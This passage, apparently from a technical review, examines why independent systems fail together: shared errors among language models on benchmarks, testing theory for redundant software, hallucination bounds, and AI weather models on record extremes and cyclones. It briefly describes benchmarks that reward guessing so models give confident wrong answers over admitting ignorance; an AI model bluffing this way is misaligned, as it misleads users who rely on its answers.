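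The models may have shared little apart from the difficulty of the questions. But the analysis estimated difficulty from the models' own answers, so it might have counted a shared blind spot as difficulty. A further experiment showed that this can happen. The researchers trained 57 models to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Forty of these were random forests, which combine the outputs of many decision trees and are likely to make similar mistakes to one another.

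When the analysis included only random forests, their failures appeared almost uncorrelated, because inputs that were hard for random forests counted as hard for any model. The correlation appeared as the researchers added other kinds of model. The same happened with OpenAI's language models when the researchers added other companies' models. Shared construction is therefore hardest to detect when every system in the sample has it.

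Adding models can also change the result, so someone has to decide which systems belong in the comparison. The last 25 models added to the income experiment were artificial, and each was equally likely to be right about every person. Such models will make the inputs look more alike in difficulty, which leaves more of the real models' agreement unexplained.

The evidence is clearer for the 451 models, most of which have downloadable weights. When the researchers described each model by two kinds of ability instead of one, the models formed two clusters. These clusters matched developer and model family better than they matched strengths in particular subjects. The researchers concluded that there was some monoculture among these models, but they could not tell whether there was any among the 72.

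Correlation that remains after accounting for difficulty can also come from a test's format. *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,348 language models on 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. It extended the Rasch model by placing every language model and every question on a map, where a language model is more likely to succeed on questions near it.

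In one task about following directions, the questions formed two separate groups on the map, the 145 whose correct answer was "No" and the 105 whose correct answer was "Yes". Models apparently differed in how readily they gave each answer. Two models that both lean towards "No" will fail together on the "Yes" questions, whether or not they misunderstand the same directions.

Luo and colleagues also tested 18 models on four benchmarks and varied how the models answered. Questions with the same correct answer clustered more strongly when the models chose a letter, such as B, than when the scoring used the text of each option. Part of what looks like a shared weakness may therefore disappear outside multiple-choice tests.

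### Choosing the same wrong answer

Another approach is to count how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong. Kim and colleagues did this for two public leaderboards. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, pairs among 349 models chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with the 13% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, with 71 models, the figures were 60% and 33%.

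Random choice is too low a baseline here, for much the same reason that independence is. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so models with nothing in common could still choose the same one. Comparing agreement across pairs of models is more informative, because every pair on a leaderboard answered the same questions. Kim and colleagues estimated how agreement varied with the characteristics of each pair.

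| Characteristic of the pair | Added agreement, Hugging Face | Added agreement, HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Same base architecture | 7.6 points | not available |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 points | 13.5 points |

The effects of sharing a company or an architecture are evidence for shared construction. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. Tempting wrong answers are unlikely to explain this, because other models were given the same options and agreed far less.

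Accuracy is harder to interpret. Developers of the best models may be converging on similar data and methods, but mistakes in the answer key could also make these models' errors look more alike. Suppose the key is wrong on 2% of questions, and two models answer all of those questions correctly. Both will be marked wrong for giving the same answers. These questions make up a twentieth of each model's recorded errors if it is marked wrong on 40% of all questions, but a fifth if it is marked wrong on only 10%.

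Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Their measure, CAPA, uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so it registers how confident the models are as well as which option they prefer:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

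Observed agreement is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each chose according to its own probabilities. Expected agreement is the same chance if each model gave its average probability to the right option on every question and divided the rest equally among the wrong ones. For example, if two models give the right option an average probability of 0.8 and there are four options, their expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3, or 0.653. If their observed agreement is 0.75, their CAPA is about 0.28.

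Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same band. CAPA rose with accuracy on both benchmarks, including in all 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro. Most of the other measures they tried showed the same trend, but one that compares the models' full probability distributions did not.

CAPA's baseline treats all questions as equally hard. To check whether difficulty could explain why similarity rises with accuracy, Goel and colleagues grouped the questions by how many models had answered them correctly. Average similarity was about the same in each group, though slightly higher for the hardest questions, and they concluded that difficulty was not a significant cause. But this check does not show how much similarity would remain after correcting for the spread in difficulty, or whether the remainder would still rise with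 accuracy.

The comparison of individual models gives better evidence about construction. It includes versions of several models before and after *instruction tuning*, further training that teaches a model to follow requests. Falcon Mamba has a different internal design from the other three models, which are all transformers.

| Pair of models | CAPA before tuning | CAPA after tuning |
|---|---|---|
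| Falcon Mamba and Falcon transformer | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Falcon Mamba and Llama | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Falcon Mamba and Mistral | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Falcon transformer and Llama | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Falcon transformer and Mistral | 0.02 | 0.16 |

The tuned versions were much more alike, even when they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues suggest that developers may use similar datasets for tuning. Among the untuned models, the two Falcon models were the most alike despite their different designs, so training data may matter more than architecture. However, these are only a few models, and tuning may also have changed their accuracy.

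### Errors in the same direction

Numerical estimates show whether two models erred in the same direction, which right-or-wrong scores don't. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*) used Fermi questions, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate roughly. Fifteen open-weight models gave 2.5 million answers to 529 questions. Errors were measured in powers of ten, so an answer a hundred times too high had an error of +2, and one a hundred times too low had an error of −2.

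The researchers divided each error into a part shared by all of a model's answers to the same question and a part that varied between attempts. The shared part accounted for about 91% of the variance for a typical model. Once they allowed for it, separate attempts by the same model were uncorrelated, so each attempt was independent given the question, as Eckhardt and Lee's theory assumes.

The models also tended to err in the same direction on the same questions. All fifteen overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. Even with this tendency removed, two models' average errors correlated at between 0.60 and 0.69.

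If a question were merely hard, models would miss by a wide margin, but some would guess too high and others too low. When they miss in the same direction, something else must be causing it, such as a false figure that is common in their training text. The question itself could also be responsible, for instance if its wording suggests the wrong unit to any reader.

Fortuna and Bertalanič could not identify the cause. Errors in the answer key were not the main cause, since removing the 5.5% of questions that an audit flagged made little difference. Pairs of models from the same family were not detectably more correlated than other pairs. This counts against family-specific designs as the main cause, but not against training text that all the families share.

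### Predicting joint failures from unrelated text

If shared construction makes models fail together, signs of that construction might be visible in text unrelated to the test. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for such signs in 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts.

They measured how different two models' writing was with a file compressor, which shortens text by exploiting repeated patterns. If two texts have many patterns in common, compressing them together saves a lot of space. Where C is the size of a compressed text, the distance between texts x and y is:

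(C(x and y together) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / the larger of C(x) and C(y)

For example, two texts that compress to 100 and 120 bytes separately and to 180 bytes together have a distance of 80 / 120, or 0.67. The researchers then scrambled the order of the characters in each text, measured the distance again, and used the results to remove the part of the distance that came only from how often each character appeared.

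Next, they tested the same models on ten benchmarks and recorded how often each pair gave the same wrong answer. For each pair, their baseline used the other 36 models to estimate how likely models in general were to choose each question's wrong answers, which is an improvement on assuming random choice.

Pairs of models whose writing differed more gave the same wrong answer less often. The rank correlation was −0.22 (95% interval −0.31 to −0.12) after allowing for the models' accuracy and how similar their answers were in meaning. It was negative on all ten benchmarks, but clearly different from zero on only four. The average excess over the baseline was 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar writing and 0.086 for those with the least similar.

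This is evidence for shared construction, because all the pairs answered the same benchmark questions and the measure of their writing came from different text. However, the relationship is fairly weak and depends on correcting for character frequencies. Without that correction, pairs whose writing differed more failed together slightly more often. The remaining excess of 0.086 is also ambiguous, because Tieman and Markou's baseline accounts for tempting wrong answers but not for some questions being harder than others.

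## Why rare inputs tend to be hard for every system

Rare inputs tend to be hard in practice, although Eckhardt and Lee's theory doesn't require them to be. Programmers fix the faults that their tests reveal, and machine-learning models learn patterns from their training examples. Both processes work best on common inputs, so systems that share tests or training data can fail on the same rare ones.

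### How testing makes rare inputs harder

Testing reveals a fault only if a test input triggers it, so random testing finds faults on common inputs quickly and faults on rare ones slowly. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* (Popov and Littlewood, 2004) extends Eckhardt and Lee's theory to versions that improve through testing. In its simplest case, testers notice every failure, and programmers remove the faults responsible without introducing new ones.

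Suppose a program has to handle 50 common kinds of input that each make up 1 in 100 inputs, 300 occasional kinds that each make up 1 in 1,000, and 2,000 rare kinds that each make up 1 in 10,000. Every team has a 10% chance of mishandling any given kind. Before testing, all inputs are therefore equally hard, and two versions fail together on 1% of inputs, as independence predicts. Each version is then tested on 1,000 inputs drawn at random from actual use.

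| Kind of input | Share of use | Chance that a suite misses a given kind | One version fails after testing | Both fail, separate suites | Both fail, same suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 50% | 0.004% | 0.0004% | about 0 | about 0 |
| Occasional | 30% | 37% | 3.7% | 0.14% | 0.37% |
| Rare | 20% | 90% | 9.0% | 0.82% | 0.90% |
| All inputs | 100% | | 2.9% | 0.20% | 0.29% |

Testing has made the rare kinds of input about 21,000 times as hard as the common ones, although all kinds started out equally hard. Because difficulty is now uneven, the versions' failures have also become dependent. Joint failures are much less frequent than before testing, but with separate test suites they are 2.4 times as frequent as they would be if the versions failed independently.

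With a shared suite they are 3.4 times the baseline. If one version still fails on an input, the shared suite must have missed that kind of input, so the other version is as likely to fail there as if nobody had tested it. Knight and Leveson tried to avoid this problem by giving each program a different set of entry tests.

In Popov and Littlewood's notation, ζ(x) is the difficulty of input x after testing, and ξ(x, t) is the share of versions that still fail on x after a particular suite t. Two versions with separate suites both fail on x with probability ζ(x)². When they share a randomly chosen suite T, the probability is:

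P(both fail on x) = ζ(x)² + Var(ξ(x, T))

The variance is large when some suites would catch the fault and others would miss it. Sharing a suite therefore does the most harm on the occasional inputs in the example, where it raises joint failures from 0.14% to 0.37%. It makes little difference on the rare inputs, because almost any suite would miss them.

If tests are expensive to write but cheap to run, running both suites on both versions can be a better use of money than testing each version with a separate suite. In the example, this would keep joint failures at 0.20%, the same as with separate suites, and cut each version's own failure rate from 2.9% to 2.0%.

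Testers who don't know the correct outputs sometimes run two versions on the same inputs and investigate whenever the outputs differ. Popov and Littlewood consider the worst case for this method, in which versions that fail together always give the same wrong output, so the testers never notice a joint failure. Each version improves only on inputs that the other already handled correctly, so a system that works whenever either version does becomes no more reliable.

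Instructions to the teams can have similar effects. When a manager clarifies an ambiguous requirement for every team, the clarification acts like a shared test of the inputs it covers. If it is wrong, every version may fail on those inputs.

A rare input can still be safe if tests of common inputs run the same code. For example, a system may process a rare, large bank transfer with the same code as common, small ones. Testers can also try inputs that are likely to cause failures instead of imitating ordinary use. If they include 29 February in every test suite, it may become one of the best-tested dates. But if all teams use the same list of difficult cases, none of them will test a case that is missing from it.

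### Facts that appear only once

Training data affects what a model knows much as a test suite affects which faults remain in a program. No rule connects people's names to their birthdays, so a language model can learn a birthday only if its training text contains it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses such facts to derive a lower limit on the error rate. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a *base model* (one trained only to predict text) should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

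This result rests on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a naturalist catches 100 butterflies and 20 of them belong to species caught only once, the next butterfly has about a 20% chance of belonging to a new species. Similarly, the share of facts that appear only once in the training text indicates how often the model will be asked about a fact missing from that text. A model could memorise every birthday that appears once and still have to guess the ones that never appear.

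The full bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, s is the number of facts seen only once divided by N, and W is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's confidence differs from the frequencies in its training text. Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary training on text keeps δ small.

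For 100 million examples with s = 0.2, the bound is 0.2 − 0.0055 − 0.0146 − δ, or about 18% if δ is zero. With only 10,000 examples, the third term alone is 0.9, so the bound is negative and therefore uninformative. Kalai and colleagues also describe a training method whose error rate is at most slightly above s, so with enough data the bound is nearly exact.

The bound applies to any training method, so it still holds for two companies that train different architectures on the same text. If 20% of questions concern birthdays missing from that text, and both models guess, both will be wrong on almost all of those questions. They will then share errors on nearly 20% of all questions, about five times the 4% expected if they failed independently.

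Collecting separate data, like using separate test suites, helps most with moderately rare facts and does little for the rarest. A fact that appears on average once per collection has a 37% chance of being missing from one collection and a 14% chance of being missing from both of two collections. For a fact that appears on average once in ten collections, the chances are 90% and 82%.

The earlier bound in Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) covered neither questions nor "I don't know" answers. *Innovation* (2026) notes that one form of that bound becomes uninformative once the training collection is large enough compared with the number of plausible statements it leaves out. In experiments, *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) found that the exact relationship between facts seen once in training and errors varied considerably with the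 model and the data. The theory is therefore better at explaining why these errors occur than at predicting a particular model's error rate.

A finished product can also avoid the errors by looking facts up or admitting ignorance. But developers compare their models on many of the same benchmarks, and Kalai and colleagues found that nine out of ten popular ones gave no credit for "I don't know". On those benchmarks, a model that guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that admits uncertainty. This encourages every developer to build models that give wrong answers about rare facts instead of admitting ignorance, which would at least warn the user to look elsewhere.

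### Seven models and 500 obscure questions

Models that lack the same fact can still give different wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. All three were wrong, but each gave a different title, so anyone who compared the answers would have known that at least two were false.

A larger test, *HyperBrowseComp* (Aji, Ramadhan and colleagues, 2026), has 500 questions about obscure but publicly available facts. One requires finding a street in a YouTuber's video of a driving game, identifying the bank that stands there in real life, and reading its pay report for 2010. Seven models from six developers tried to answer the questions without internet access, and all seven failed on 379 of them (76%).

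Since two or more models were right on 54 questions, the seven models must have given at least 175 right answers in 3,500 attempts, an average of at least 5%. If their failures had been independent, all seven would have failed on at most about 349 questions. The true excess of shared failures could be larger than this bound implies, because the published counts don't show how often each model was right.

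The models' rare knowledge did not overlap completely either. On 67 of the 121 questions, only one model was right, although some of those answers may have been lucky guesses.

These results don't separate rarity from other causes of difficulty. The people who wrote the questions set out to make them hard, many questions require several steps of reasoning, and nearly two-thirds of those in the final benchmark depend on videos, images or other evidence besides text. Search supplies only some of what the models lack. After Aji and colleagues removed 77 of the easier questions, the best of five models with web access answered 32% of the rest.

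### Rare sums and common letters

Kalai and colleagues' bound covers only facts that follow no pattern. It does not apply to a sum such as 48,317 + 20,655, which a calculator gets right even if nobody has written it down.

Common inputs can also be hard for every system. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", its output was 2 or 3 in ten separate attempts. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better. Letters of the alphabet are common, but language models process text in chunks, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than letter by letter.

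DeepSeek-R1, which works through problems step by step, spelled the word out and counted correctly. It came from the same company as DeepSeek-V3 and probably learned from similar data, so working step by step seems to have mattered more than any new facts.

### Weather that breaks records

Weather forecasting allows a more direct comparison between methods. Physics-based models use equations to calculate how the atmosphere will move, and these equations work the same way whether or not the weather breaks a historical record. AI weather models learn from past weather, usually from ERA5, a reconstruction made by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

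*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares three AI models built by separate teams, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. It tests them on records, meaning values more extreme than any in ERA5 for the same place and month between 1979 and 2017. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records over land, as well as 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Each record is for a single place and time, so one heatwave can account for thousands.

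The AI models usually forecast ordinary weather better than HRES, but HRES forecast record-breaking weather better at nearly all forecast ranges. All three AI models forecast too little heat for hot records and too little cold for cold ones. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft cap on the forecasts and conclude that the models extrapolate poorly beyond their training data.

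In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report how many of 2022's records each model missed. A model missed a record if its forecast did not cross the old one. They replaced FuXi with another AI model, Aurora, and combined forecasts from one to ten days ahead. The last two columns are derived from the paper's miss rates and do not appear in the paper itself.

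| Type of record | HRES | Pangu-Weather | GraphCast | Aurora | All three AI models miss, if independent | All three miss, possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 47% | 82% | 70% | 73% | 42% | 25–70% |
| Cold | 49% | 94% | 70% | 65% | 43% | 29–65% |
| Wind | 62% | 96% | 91% | 90% | 79% | 77–90% |

All three AI models must have missed the same 77% or more of the wind records. Any one of them would therefore be a poor backup for the others, but this overlap doesn't show that their misses were linked. Even independent models with miss rates this high would all have missed the same 79% of records.

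Zhang and colleagues found that the AI models' forecasts of records were positively correlated, and inferred that the models tend to make errors on the same events. But two accurate models would both forecast the records that really occurred, so their forecasts would be correlated even if their errors were unrelated. Showing that the errors are linked would require comparing them event by event.

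### Forecasting an average

The models may err in the same direction because of what they were trained to do. Developers train GraphCast and similar models to give a single forecast with the smallest squared error. The best forecast by this measure is the average of all the outcomes that could follow from the current weather.

Suppose the record is 40°C, and tomorrow has a 75% chance of reaching 38°C and a 25% chance of reaching 42°C. The average is 39°C, so a perfect forecast of the average will be three degrees too low whenever the record is broken. Any two models trained to predict the average will err in the same direction on records, even if they share no data. HRES instead simulates one possible future, which may be hotter or cooler than the average.

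Judging forecasts only on days when a record occurred favours models that forecast records too often, since it ignores false alarms. Biegert and colleagues found that HRES, a physics-based model, forecast 52% more heat records than occurred, and that 65% of its heat-record forecasts were false alarms, compared with 29% for Aurora, an AI model. HRES generally did best when they scored only the observed records, but the AI models did better at longer ranges on a measure that also penalised false alarms. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) found that after the same statistical correction, the AI models usually had more potential to predict extremes than the physics-based ones.

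Newer AI models produce an *ensemble*, a set of possible forecasts whose spread indicates how likely each outcome is. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared 2022 forecasts from two Google DeepMind models, WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast, with those from ECMWF's physics-based ensemble.

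Depending on the forecast range, 39–45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% and 11–21% for the two AI models. A system that learns from past weather is therefore not always worse than a physics-based one at forecasting unprecedented heat. A simple statistical correction, fitted to physics-based forecasts from 2018 and 2019, reduced the physics-based ensemble's share to 9–16%, so correcting errors that also appear in ordinary conditions can improve a system's forecasts of rare events.

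The AI models' lead depends partly on the data used to check the forecasts. ERA5 contained about 623,000 heat records for 2022, and ECMWF's operational data contained about 796,000, but only 317,000 appeared in both. When checked against ERA5, the AI models no longer beat the physics-based ensemble on every measure. When checked against readings from 5,778 weather stations, they missed 50–52% of records, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble. A false record in the data would make several good models appear to fail together.

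*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI ensembles and found that they did not all err in the same direction. In two-day forecasts of heat far beyond the old record, ArchesWeatherGen and WeatherNext 2 assigned probabilities about two-thirds of the observed frequency. U-Cast and GenCast-mini assigned more than twice the observed frequency, and the physics-based ensemble assigned eight times. All four AI models had trained on ERA5, so shared data did not push them in the same direction. However, heat this extreme occurred at only 28 combinations of place and time, which may belong to just a few weather events.

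The four AI ensembles scored better than the physics-based one on heat and cold records, but their results for wind were mixed. A better score did not always mean better forecasts of the records themselves. At two days ahead, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's advantage on heat records came from giving fewer false alarms when no record occurred.

### Storms stronger than any in training

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether missing training examples cause failures on extreme storms. They trained one version of the weather model FourCastNet on all ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015 and another on the same data without Category 3–5 cyclones, the strongest three of the five categories. They then tested both on Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

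The two versions were about equally accurate on global weather, but the one trained without strong cyclones could not accurately forecast the Category 5 storms. An ordinary accuracy test would therefore not have revealed this failure. The comparison is strong evidence that the missing examples caused it, though it covers only one model design.

Sun and colleagues also removed strong cyclones from the training data for just the North Atlantic or just the western Pacific. The model then showed promise in applying what it had learned from strong storms in one region to another. Rarity in one region may therefore do little harm if similar events are common enough elsewhere. GraphCast forecast Dubai's unprecedented 2024 rainfall well. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this may be possible when a new event resembles past extremes in other regions, an idea that *Predicting regional gray swans via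 translocation* (2026) examines for the Dubai storm.

Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested newer AI ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones and found that performance differed greatly between forecasts of position and of strength. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, forecast position better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms they compared in 2025. But FGN and GenCast, another AI ensemble, both tended to underestimate the strongest winds, by similar amounts at short and medium ranges. The physics-based ensemble came closer to the actual wind strength.

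The training data probably contributed to this weakness. ERA5 underestimates the strongest cyclone winds, and both AI models learned from it before further training on ECMWF's operational data. Even after that training, the cyclone strengths they forecast remained close to ERA5's. Training on such data would make a model forecast winds that are too weak even if strong cyclones were common. FGN and GenCast also come from the same company, so their similar errors may partly reflect similar engineering. NVIDIA's FourCastNet 3, trained on ERA5 alone, had a smaller average wind error than a version of GenCast trained on the same data, for forecasts up to about six days ahead.

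Adding other data can help close the gap. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (2026) describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a model trained on general weather data and a worldwide database of historical cyclones. On storms from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts of position, strength and size were on average as accurate as forecasts that leading operational models made at least a day closer to the event. Including it in a weighted average of several models' forecasts also improved that average substantially. The improvement could mean that its errors differed from the other models' errors, but a more accurate model can improve an average even when the errors overlap.

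## Whether failures are more strongly linked on the hardest inputs

Rare inputs are often hard for every system, so systems often fail on them together. When some inputs are harder than others, it follows almost automatically that most joint failures fall on the hard ones. This does not show that failures are more strongly linked on hard inputs than on easy ones. That claim has to be tested by measurement, and the result can depend on which measure of the link is used.

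Joint failures can cluster on the hardest inputs even if systems fail independently at each level of difficulty. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tested language models on 6,529 questions about terms in 303 contracts without showing them how the contracts defined those terms. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored how hard each question was. The observed error rate rose from 1.0% among the questions it scored easiest to 52.3% among the hardest, and the hardest 23% of questions produced about 66% of the errors. If two models both had the error rates implied by this split, and failed independently of each other within the hardest 23% and within the rest, about 93% of their joint failures would still fall in the hardest 23%.

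### Four ways to measure the link

Suppose two versions receive the same 10,000 easy inputs and 10,000 hard ones. Each version fails on 200 easy inputs and 4,000 hard ones. Both fail on 60 of the same easy inputs and 2,080 of the same hard ones. In the table, p is each version's failure rate and J is the joint failure rate.

| | Formula | Easy inputs | Hard inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each version fails | p | 2% | 40% |
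| Both fail | J | 0.6% | 20.8% |
| Independence baseline | p² | 0.04% | 16% |
| Excess over the baseline | J − p² | 0.56 points | 4.8 points |
| Ratio to the baseline | J / p² | 15 | 1.3 |
| Chance that the second fails if the first did | J / p | 30% | 52% |
| φ | (J − p²) / (p − p²) | 0.29 | 0.20 |

The hard inputs account for 97% of the joint failures. The versions are more strongly linked on the hard inputs if we measure the link by the excess or the chance of a second failure, but more strongly linked on the easy inputs if we measure it by the ratio or φ.

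The range of each measure differs between the two groups. Two versions cannot fail together more often than either fails alone, so their joint failure rate can exceed the rate expected under independence by at most 1.96 points on the easy inputs and 24 points on the hard ones. For the same reason, the ratio of the joint failure rate to the expected rate can be at most 50 on the easy inputs and 2.5 on the hard ones. Even if the versions were independent, the chance that one fails when the other has failed would be 2% on the easy inputs and 40% on the hard ones.

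When two versions have the same failure rate, φ is the actual excess divided by the largest possible excess. This makes it the fairest of the four measures for comparing groups with different failure rates, but it still varies with the failure rate. For example, a version might fail on an input when a strain score passes a threshold, with each version's scores following a bell curve across inputs. If the two versions' scores have a correlation of 0.5, φ will be about 0.15 when each version fails on 2% of inputs and about 0.33 when each fails on 40%. The correlation between the underlying scores, called the *tetrachoric correlation*, removes this effect if the bell curves are realistic.

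The best measure depends on the decision. Someone whose first system has just failed needs the chance that the second will fail too. An engineer who wants to know how many joint failures they would miss by assuming independence needs the excess over the number that assumption predicts.

None of the four shows why the versions are linked. In Eckhardt and Lee's theory, the excess within a group equals the variance of the difficulty function θ among that group's inputs. The excess on the example's hard inputs would arise without any shared construction if their difficulty averaged 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.22. A hard group that mixes moderately hard inputs with nearly impossible ones will therefore show more dependence than a group whose inputs are closer in difficulty. This source of dependence disappears in a group of one input, as it did for repeated attempts by one model in Fortuna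 and Bertalanič's study.

### Sorting inputs without creating a false result

Judging which inputs are hard by counting how many versions failed on each can distort the result. Suppose two independent versions each fail on 4,000 of 10,000 inputs, and a researcher calls an input hard if at least one of them failed on it. There are 6,400 such inputs, and each version fails on 62.5% of them. Independence within this group would give 2,500 joint failures, but there are only 1,600. The failures therefore look negatively correlated on hard inputs (φ = −0.6), even though the versions fail independently across the full set.

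Using many versions reduces this distortion, and having other versions or people rate difficulty avoids it. But people are not always good judges of what is hard for a model. *AraLingBench* (2025), a test of Arabic grammar and other language skills, included difficulty ratings from human annotators. The models' median accuracy was 58% on questions rated easy, 50% on medium ones and 54% on hard ones.

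Inputs can also be sorted by rarity, but rarity does not affect every model equally. In *CommonWhy* (2026), a test of reasoning about causes, all the language models did worse on questions about entities with few entries in the database Wikidata. *Beyond Questions* (2026) found a less regular pattern in what models could state about such entities. DeepSeek V3.2's statements were correct 37% of the time for the least documented entities and 48% for the most documented, while Llama 4 Scout's accuracy stayed between 43% and 46%. These averages cannot show whether two models fail on the same rare entities.

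### Faces that divided the annotators

Toups and colleagues sorted the face photographs in FER+ by how much the ten annotators disagreed, from 0% to 50%. As disagreement increased, the commercial systems' excess over the independence baseline grew, but the ratio to the baseline shrank. They point out that the direction of the relationship therefore depends on the measure used.

The limits on each measure could produce both the rising excess and the falling ratio. Across all the photographs, the systems' error rates were 15.6%, 31.6% and 32.3%. At those rates, the ratio can be at most 9.8 and the excess at most 14 points. If every error rate were twice as high, the largest possible ratio would fall to about 2.4 and the largest possible excess would rise to about 18 points. The systems made more errors on ambiguous photographs, so we would expect both trends even if the link between their failures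 had not changed. The result is therefore not evidence that the link is stronger or weaker on hard photographs.

Toups and colleagues' comparison of two skin-lesion models with two dermatologists, described earlier, is more informative. The models' failures were linked on the images that both doctors got wrong but not on those that both got right, so the excess, the ratio and φ were all higher on the harder images. This is evidence that failures are more strongly linked on hard inputs, but it comes from only two models and two doctors, and the researchers warn against generalising from it.

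### Ordinary tests and edge cases in AI-written code

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, compared ordinary inputs with edge cases on a much larger scale. Edge cases are inputs that have an unusual structure or are at the limits of what a problem allows, such as the longest permitted list.

The researchers started with 1,651 programming-contest problems and removed those that were too hard, too easy or too short, along with six that had more than one valid output, leaving 224. Twelve language models, including GPT-4.1-mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-v3.2, wrote programs for each problem in Python, C++, Java, C and Rust. The researchers used three kinds of prompt, which asked the model simply to write a program, to reason step by step, or to find an unconventional solution. Each model made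 five attempts with every combination of language and prompt, for a total of 900 attempts per problem across the twelve models.

As in Knight and Leveson's experiment, programs had to pass an entry test, which here consisted of three basic inputs. About 41% of the programs failed it, 40% passed every test, and 19% passed the entry test but failed at least one other. The analysis of which tests failed together included only programs with at least one failure.

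For each pair of programs, Nogueira and colleagues counted the tests that both failed. If program 1 fails F₁ of T tests and program 2 fails F₂, independence predicts E = F₁F₂ / T joint failures. The score for the pair measures how far the observed number, O, lies above this, in standard deviations:

Z = (O − E) / √(F₁F₂(T − F₁)(T − F₂) / (T²(T − 1)))

| | Ordinary tests | Edge cases |
|---|---|---|
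| Average score, Z | 2.04 | 3.39 |
| Pairs with a statistically significant link | 65.9% | 71.8% |

Nogueira and colleagues conclude that the programs' failures become more closely aligned on edge cases. But each problem had ten ordinary tests and an average of 20.6 edge cases, and the score depends on the number of tests. The formula simplifies to:

Z = φ × √(T − 1)

Two programs that fail exactly the same tests have a φ of 1 however many tests there are, but their score rises from 3 on ten tests to about 4.4 on 20.6. The average score of 3.39 on edge cases is higher than any pair could have scored on the ordinary tests.

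Dividing each average score by √(T − 1) gives a φ of roughly 0.68 on ordinary tests and 0.77 on edge cases. If φ had stayed at 0.68, the average score on edge cases would still have been about 3.0. The difference in the number of tests therefore explains roughly 70% of the rise in the score.

These φ values are approximate because they are based on averages, and the number of edge cases varied by problem. They also assume that the three entry tests were separate from the ten ordinary tests. If the three were among the ten, only seven were left for the comparison, and φ on ordinary tests would be about 0.83. The link between failures would then be slightly weaker on edge cases than on ordinary inputs.

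The number of tests also affects how many pairs count as significantly linked. At the usual 5% threshold for a positive link, a pair needs a φ of about 0.55 on ten tests but only about 0.37 on 20.6 tests. The share of significantly linked pairs rose from 65.9% to 71.8%, which is a modest increase given how much lower the required φ was.

Even a real rise in φ would not prove that programs share more faults on edge cases, because the baseline treats all tests in a category as equally hard, a limitation Nogueira and colleagues acknowledge. For example, if a category had one enormous input among twenty smaller ones, many programs could fail on that input for different reasons.

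Comparing pairs of programs from the same model with pairs from different models gives better evidence, because both kinds of pair faced the same tests. The average score was higher for pairs from the same model, by 0.36 on ordinary tests and 0.78 on edge cases. Adjusting for the number of tests reduces these gaps to about 0.12 and 0.18 in φ. The adjusted gap is about 50% larger on edge cases, which suggests that sharing a model has a larger effect there. This comparison is also approximate because it uses the same averages.

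The faults the researchers found suggest how this could happen. They inspected about 650 faulty programs for fifteen problems. In one problem, many programs repeated a step K times when a short formula would have given the answer. These programs worked on small inputs and ran out of time on large ones, even when they differed in other ways. Four models wrote 209 of the 254 programs with this fault, and the strongest models did not make the mistake. In another problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most shared the same underlying flaw. They relied on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignored how the values were arranged.

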